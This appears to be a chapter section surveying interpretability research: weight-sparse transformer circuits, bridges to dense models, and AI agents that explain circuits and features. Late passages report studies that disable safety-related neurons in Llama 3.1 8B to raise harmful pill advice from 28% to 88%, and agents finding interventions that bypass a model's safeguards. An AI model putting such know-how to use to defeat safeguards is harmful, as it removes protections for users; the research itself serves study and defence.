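The features in an autoencoder or transcoder are sparse in that few are active at once, but each can still connect to almost any other. Weight sparsity limits the number of connections. As *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains, weight sparsity guarantees that there are no interference weights, but the models take a great deal of compute to train.

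In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small, sparse transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A node in their circuits is a single neuron or channel (one number that an attention head or the residual stream carries), and an edge is one nonzero weight. These circuits are much closer to the ones Olah and colleagues read from the weights of an image model than to a graph of heads and MLP blocks.

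The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token. They fixed the nodes outside the circuit at their average values over the training data. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model (one without the limit on weights) that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the intact model severely damaged its performance on the task.

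One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in two steps:

1. The first MLP block computes two values at the opening mark. One neuron is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value to the end of the text. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

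A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This procedure should fail on long lists. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list of 10 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list has 20 tokens and still two opening brackets, the average falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. Gao and colleagues found that the intact model makes this mistake on long lists, as do dense models of similar ability. They also got the intact model to close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before the list. Few circuits have yielded such specific predictions about new inputs.

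The researchers interpreted circuits for three of the 20 tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. They spent about a day on each, including time removing unnecessary nodes by hand. They were confident in their explanation of the quotation mark circuit, reasonably confident about the bracket circuit, and less sure about the one that tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. The parts of the bracket circuit have about 1,500 connections if the nodes left out of the description are included, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

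### What sparsity costs

A weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of the same ability. For a model of a given size, fewer nonzero weights make circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers have not managed to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

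They therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP layer. Training penalized translation errors. It also penalized differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can match. They don't show that the dense model processes that information through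 the same circuit. The dense model also had only four layers.

Researchers also dispute whether the circuits describe the sparse models themselves. In February 2026, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits do not reflect the models' true computations. This is plausible because Gao and colleagues' search rewards a circuit for doing the task, not for matching the model, and Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small that very different circuits can succeed under this kind of objective. Gao and colleagues also say that mean ablation is an imperfect test. The successful predictions about brackets are better evidence that the circuits are faithful, because the researchers produced the predicted errors in the unpruned model.

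One way to depend less on pruning is to interpret the weights directly. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. Explaining a behaviour still requires combining the explanations of single weights.

### Which conditions each approach meets

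Measured against the five conditions for an explanation set out earlier, the two approaches have different strengths:

| Condition | Attribution graphs | Weight-sparse circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the behaviour fully | Only with error nodes that nobody can explain | Performs the task to a set standard, but need not match the model |
| Is the mechanism the model uses | Supported for some steps by interventions; attention missing | Supported for brackets by predicted errors; disputed in general |
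| Examples share the mechanism | Avoids the problem by treating one prompt at a time | One circuit for all prompts of a narrow task |
| Each part has a function someone can state | Often, though labels are coarse | Yes in the simplest circuits; some nodes also do other jobs |
| People can follow the whole | After heavy pruning and grouping by hand | Yes for the simplest tasks |

Attribution graphs can be applied to models that people use, but their explanations are incomplete and specific to individual prompts. Explaining one prompt reveals little about how the model handles another, unless researchers show that the same features have the same function there, as they did with the "6 + 9" feature. Weight-sparse training produces circuits that people can check weight by weight, but in small models that nobody would otherwise use.

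Neither approach guarantees that a harder behaviour will have a short description. Gao and colleagues expect that even if their method scaled well, complex behaviour in capable models would produce extremely large circuits. They suggest saving effort by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. Lindsey and colleagues call their own method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe a model.

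## Whether AI systems can do the interpreting

Someone has to work out what each part of a circuit does. This took researchers about a day for each of the simplest weight-sparse circuits, and most circuits are far larger. Several groups have therefore tried giving the work to AI agents, which are language models that can run tools, read the results and decide what to try next.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. They gave it circuits that people had already found and explained, along with 20 prompts for each task. The agent studies one component at a time, in rounds:

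1. It analyses the latest experimental results.
2. It proposes three to five hypotheses about the component's role.
3. It chooses new experiments. It can look at attention patterns, patch activations between prompts it writes itself, or convert a component's output directly into logits to see which words it promotes.

The agent averaged 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component before writing a short description. Claude then grouped the components by role, using only the descriptions and the evidence cited for them.

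In one run, the agent studied head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit. It noticed that the head attends to the person who isn't giving anything and promotes that person's name. After trying other verbs, sentences with three people, and sentences about companies, it concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action. The agent credited this head alone with work it shares with the S-inhibition heads, which steer it away from the giver. The agent studied each head separately and had no tool for path patching, which Wang and colleagues had used to separate these roles.

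### Scoring the agent against people

The researchers compared the agent's answers with published explanations of six circuits:

| Behaviour | Groups in the human account | Components | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking which object is in which box | 4 | 64 heads | LLaMA-7B |
| Colours of objects | 3 | 27 heads | GPT-2 Medium |
| IOI | 6 | 18 heads | GPT-2 small |
| IOI | 7 | 14 heads | Pythia-160M |
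| Greater-Than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLP blocks | GPT-2 small |
| Completing acronyms | 3 | 8 heads | GPT-2 small |

They used three measures of agreement:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components for which a judge model, GPT-5, matches the agent's description to the right human description.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the agent's groups. GPT-5 matches each group's description to a human one, and the group's score is the share of its components that people had described that way. The final score is the average over groups.
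- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs each of the agent's groups with a different human group, choosing the pairs that agree on the most components, and gives the share of components on which they agree.

Suppose people labelled heads A, B and C as name movers and D as an inhibition head, while the agent grouped A, B and D together and put C in its own group. If GPT-5 matches both of the agent's descriptions to "name mover", the cluster functionality accuracy is (2/3 + 1)/2 = 0.83. The assignment accuracy is 0.5, because only one of the agent's groups can be paired with the name movers.

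On all three measures, the agent's agreement with people was fairly high but usually imperfect. A much simpler system, which ran a fixed set of experiments on ten prompts and had Claude write a description from all the results in a single pass, did about as well. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve the results.

Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve. In the human account of Greater-Than, one group contains all the attention heads and the other all the MLP blocks, so a system could sort these components perfectly without running the model.

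### Why agreement can mislead

The published labels are sometimes doubtful. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show this pattern. Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 varied text examples. The head may behave more regularly on IOI sentences, so the label could be too broad rather than wrong. An agent that described the head accurately could score lower because its description didn't match the label.

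The account of the box-tracking circuit has a similar problem. It labels 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. On 500 prompts, only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object more than half the time, and one did so 2% of the time. For another head, the object it promoted most strongly was a wrong one from the prompt 66% of the time.

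Claude may also have remembered the answers. When the researchers asked it about the IOI circuit without running experiments, it listed many of the heads by number, with their roles. During the analysis, though, it never mentioned recognising the task, it mostly avoided the published terms, and its answers contained errors, so the problem would have been easy to miss. For the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it didn't know the published findings but guessed a broadly similar procedure.

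To separate memory from reasoning, the researchers corrupted the experimental results on IOI by mixing each one with a randomly shuffled copy:

(1 − α) · true result + α · shuffled result.

Both systems became much less accurate once α rose above 0.7, so they were using the evidence, and Claude was not only reciting the published answer. Below that level their accuracy barely changed, either because Claude filled the gaps from memory or because the true pattern was still visible. Suppose a head places 0.8 of its attention on the right name in every prompt. At α = 0.6, the right name keeps about 0.32 and a random token gets about 0.48. But the random token differs from prompt to prompt, so the right name would still stand out across ten prompts.

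Comparing final answers also ignores how a system reached them. The agent wrote new prompts to challenge its hypotheses, which the single-pass system could not do, but the scores did not reflect this. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes also checking whether an agent's findings can be reproduced and whether they help predict what happens in new settings.

### Swapping the heads

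Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human explanation. If two heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The researchers make two separate swaps, one of the query and key weights and one of the value and output weights. The distance between two heads is

½ · (change in output from the first swap + change in output from the second swap),

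where each change measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Each head then gets a silhouette score,

(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*),

where *a* is its average distance from the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance from the heads in the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, the score is 0.75. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The averages were:

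| Behaviour | Random groups | Human groups | Agent's groups | Single-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems did better than random grouping but, on average, no better than people. Individual runs varied widely, and on acronyms the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the human groups. Higher-scoring groupings also tended to agree more with the human ones, except on IOI in Pythia-160M. The test could therefore help researchers choose among several runs.

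The test does not check whether the agent describes each group correctly. An agent that grouped the name movers correctly but called them previous token heads would get the same score. The test also covers only attention heads. Swapping two heads with different functions may change little because neither matters much on those prompts, or because backup heads compensate. Two heads in different layers could also do the same job using different directions in the residual stream, so swapping their weights would break both. Even the human groups scored at most 0.21 out of 1, which could mean that the groups are loose or that swapping is a poor measure of shared function. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

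### Circuits with known answers

Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorisation by using 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The programs determine the correct role of each of the 163 components. Their agent, HYVE, also observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it, trying up to three hypotheses. It has to assign each component to one of five types of role, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task.

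| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% |

The agents beat the 44% accuracy they would get by always choosing the most common type of role, so they learned something about the components. But they were better at naming the task than at explaining the components, because for the task they also see examples of inputs and outputs. When the researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure, it named the task equally well but intervened on the model in only 15 cases. In four cases it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

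HYVE's hypotheses usually followed from its observations, but it had more trouble testing them. In the circuit for the fraction of "x" tokens, one head averages evenly over all previous positions. HYVE claimed that the head attends mainly to "x" tokens, and proposed to test this by ablating the head and checking whether the output changed. The output should change either way, so the test could not show that the claim was wrong. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, but a badly chosen test can support the wrong explanation even when its code runs.

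Experiments helped here. Without the testing stage, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 10 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This differs from the result of Haklay and colleagues, perhaps because these agents could not rely on published answers.

Studies of single features also disagree. In *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, agents that refined their explanations through experiments predicted the activity of difficult features 7.7% more accurately than existing methods. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) also found an improvement over one-shot labels. But in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent with tools only matched a standard single-pass system, and human experts scored lower than both. The experts had a full set of tools, so their low scores may be due as much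 to the scoring method as to the experts themselves.

### Describing features by their connections

Labels based only on the text where a feature is most active can miss what caused the activation and what effect it had. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods for transcoder features that also use the connections between parts of the model.

The first, WeightLens, needs neither a collection of text nor a language model to write the labels:

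1. It compares the feature's input direction with the embedding of every token and notes the tokens that match unusually well.
2. It finds the earlier features most strongly connected to this one and adds their tokens to the list.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Many of the remaining features depend on context, which a list of tokens cannot capture. In Gemma, WeightLens's descriptions were generally clearer than those based on activating text, meaning that a language model could more easily use them to write text that activated the feature. But they more often failed to cover other text on which the feature was active.

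CircuitLens deals with features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed, through the attention heads, to a feature's activation and hides the other tokens. It then groups the examples by the heads and earlier features involved, and a language model describes each group. It can also check which of the next 15 tokens the feature helped produce.

One feature in layer 12 of Gemma was active on words with no obvious connection. The contributing tokens included "the", "this", "former" and "latter", which suggested that the feature responds to things already mentioned in the text. Another feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect, which its activations alone would not have shown, was to help produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

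CircuitLens was competitive with older methods while using 24 million tokens of text to their 2.3 billion, and it outperformed them when given the larger dataset. All the methods scored poorly on tests of whether changing a feature altered the model's output as its description implied. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy in the model and suggest testing groups of features together. Until someone does this, the descriptions are better evidence of what activates a feature than of what it contributes to a circuit.

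### Circuits that people had not explained

Some of these systems have explained parts of a circuit that people had not already explained, but none has explained a whole one. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE on ten components of a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Earlier work had described the overall mechanism but not the role of each component. Human raters judged that Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly, while GPT-5.4 described six correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro only one. Gemini's errors often came from mistaking components whose output resembled the answer for causes of the answer.

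Claude's work on one head tested its reasoning. It first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but ablating the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup and ablated it together with the two heads that normally do the job. Accuracy fell further than with those two ablated alone. Khan and colleagues had already worked out the heads' roles by hand to grade the answers, so Claude rediscovered an unpublished explanation.

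*ADAG* comes closer to a new explanation, although it follows a fixed procedure rather than choosing its own experiments. It studies a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about leftover pills. Earlier researchers had measured how changing the wording affected the advice but had not identified the neurons responsible. The program sorted the relevant neurons into 20 groups and labelled them. Switching off a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%. Doubling the activations of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, raised it to 90%. Both changes also made more of the answers incoherent.

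These interventions support the two labels but don't show step by step how the prompt works. Another label, "urgent medication reminders", was misleading. Switching off that group of neurons eliminated the harmful answers, but the researchers think the neurons are involved in following instructions generally.

Automation can also help people decide where to look. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to group the features in attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. On 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. The researchers then labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model select ten, and judged two of them interesting.

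In one of the two cases, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". River features were active although the text had not mentioned water. Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, since it went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". But a fork can be a branch of a river, so the features may only have helped to predict "Fork". An intervention that changed the later words without changing "Fork" would be better evidence of planning.

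Researchers have tested newer models mainly on narrower problems. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tested ten agents, including Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, on 20 tasks that involved finding features for given concepts among more than 131,000 candidates. Kimi K3 scored highest overall. Finding a feature for a concept is closer to localisation than to explaining how a circuit's parts work together.

Other studies test whether looking inside a model helps an agent answer practical questions about it. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) had agents read attribution graphs to detect spurious features, uncover hidden knowledge and find interventions that bypass a model's safeguards. On all three tasks, the agents did as well as or better than methods that did not use the graphs. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a different kind of tool,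 for reading the model's activations, and asked them to predict how changes to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. These agents did no better than agents that only read the transcript.
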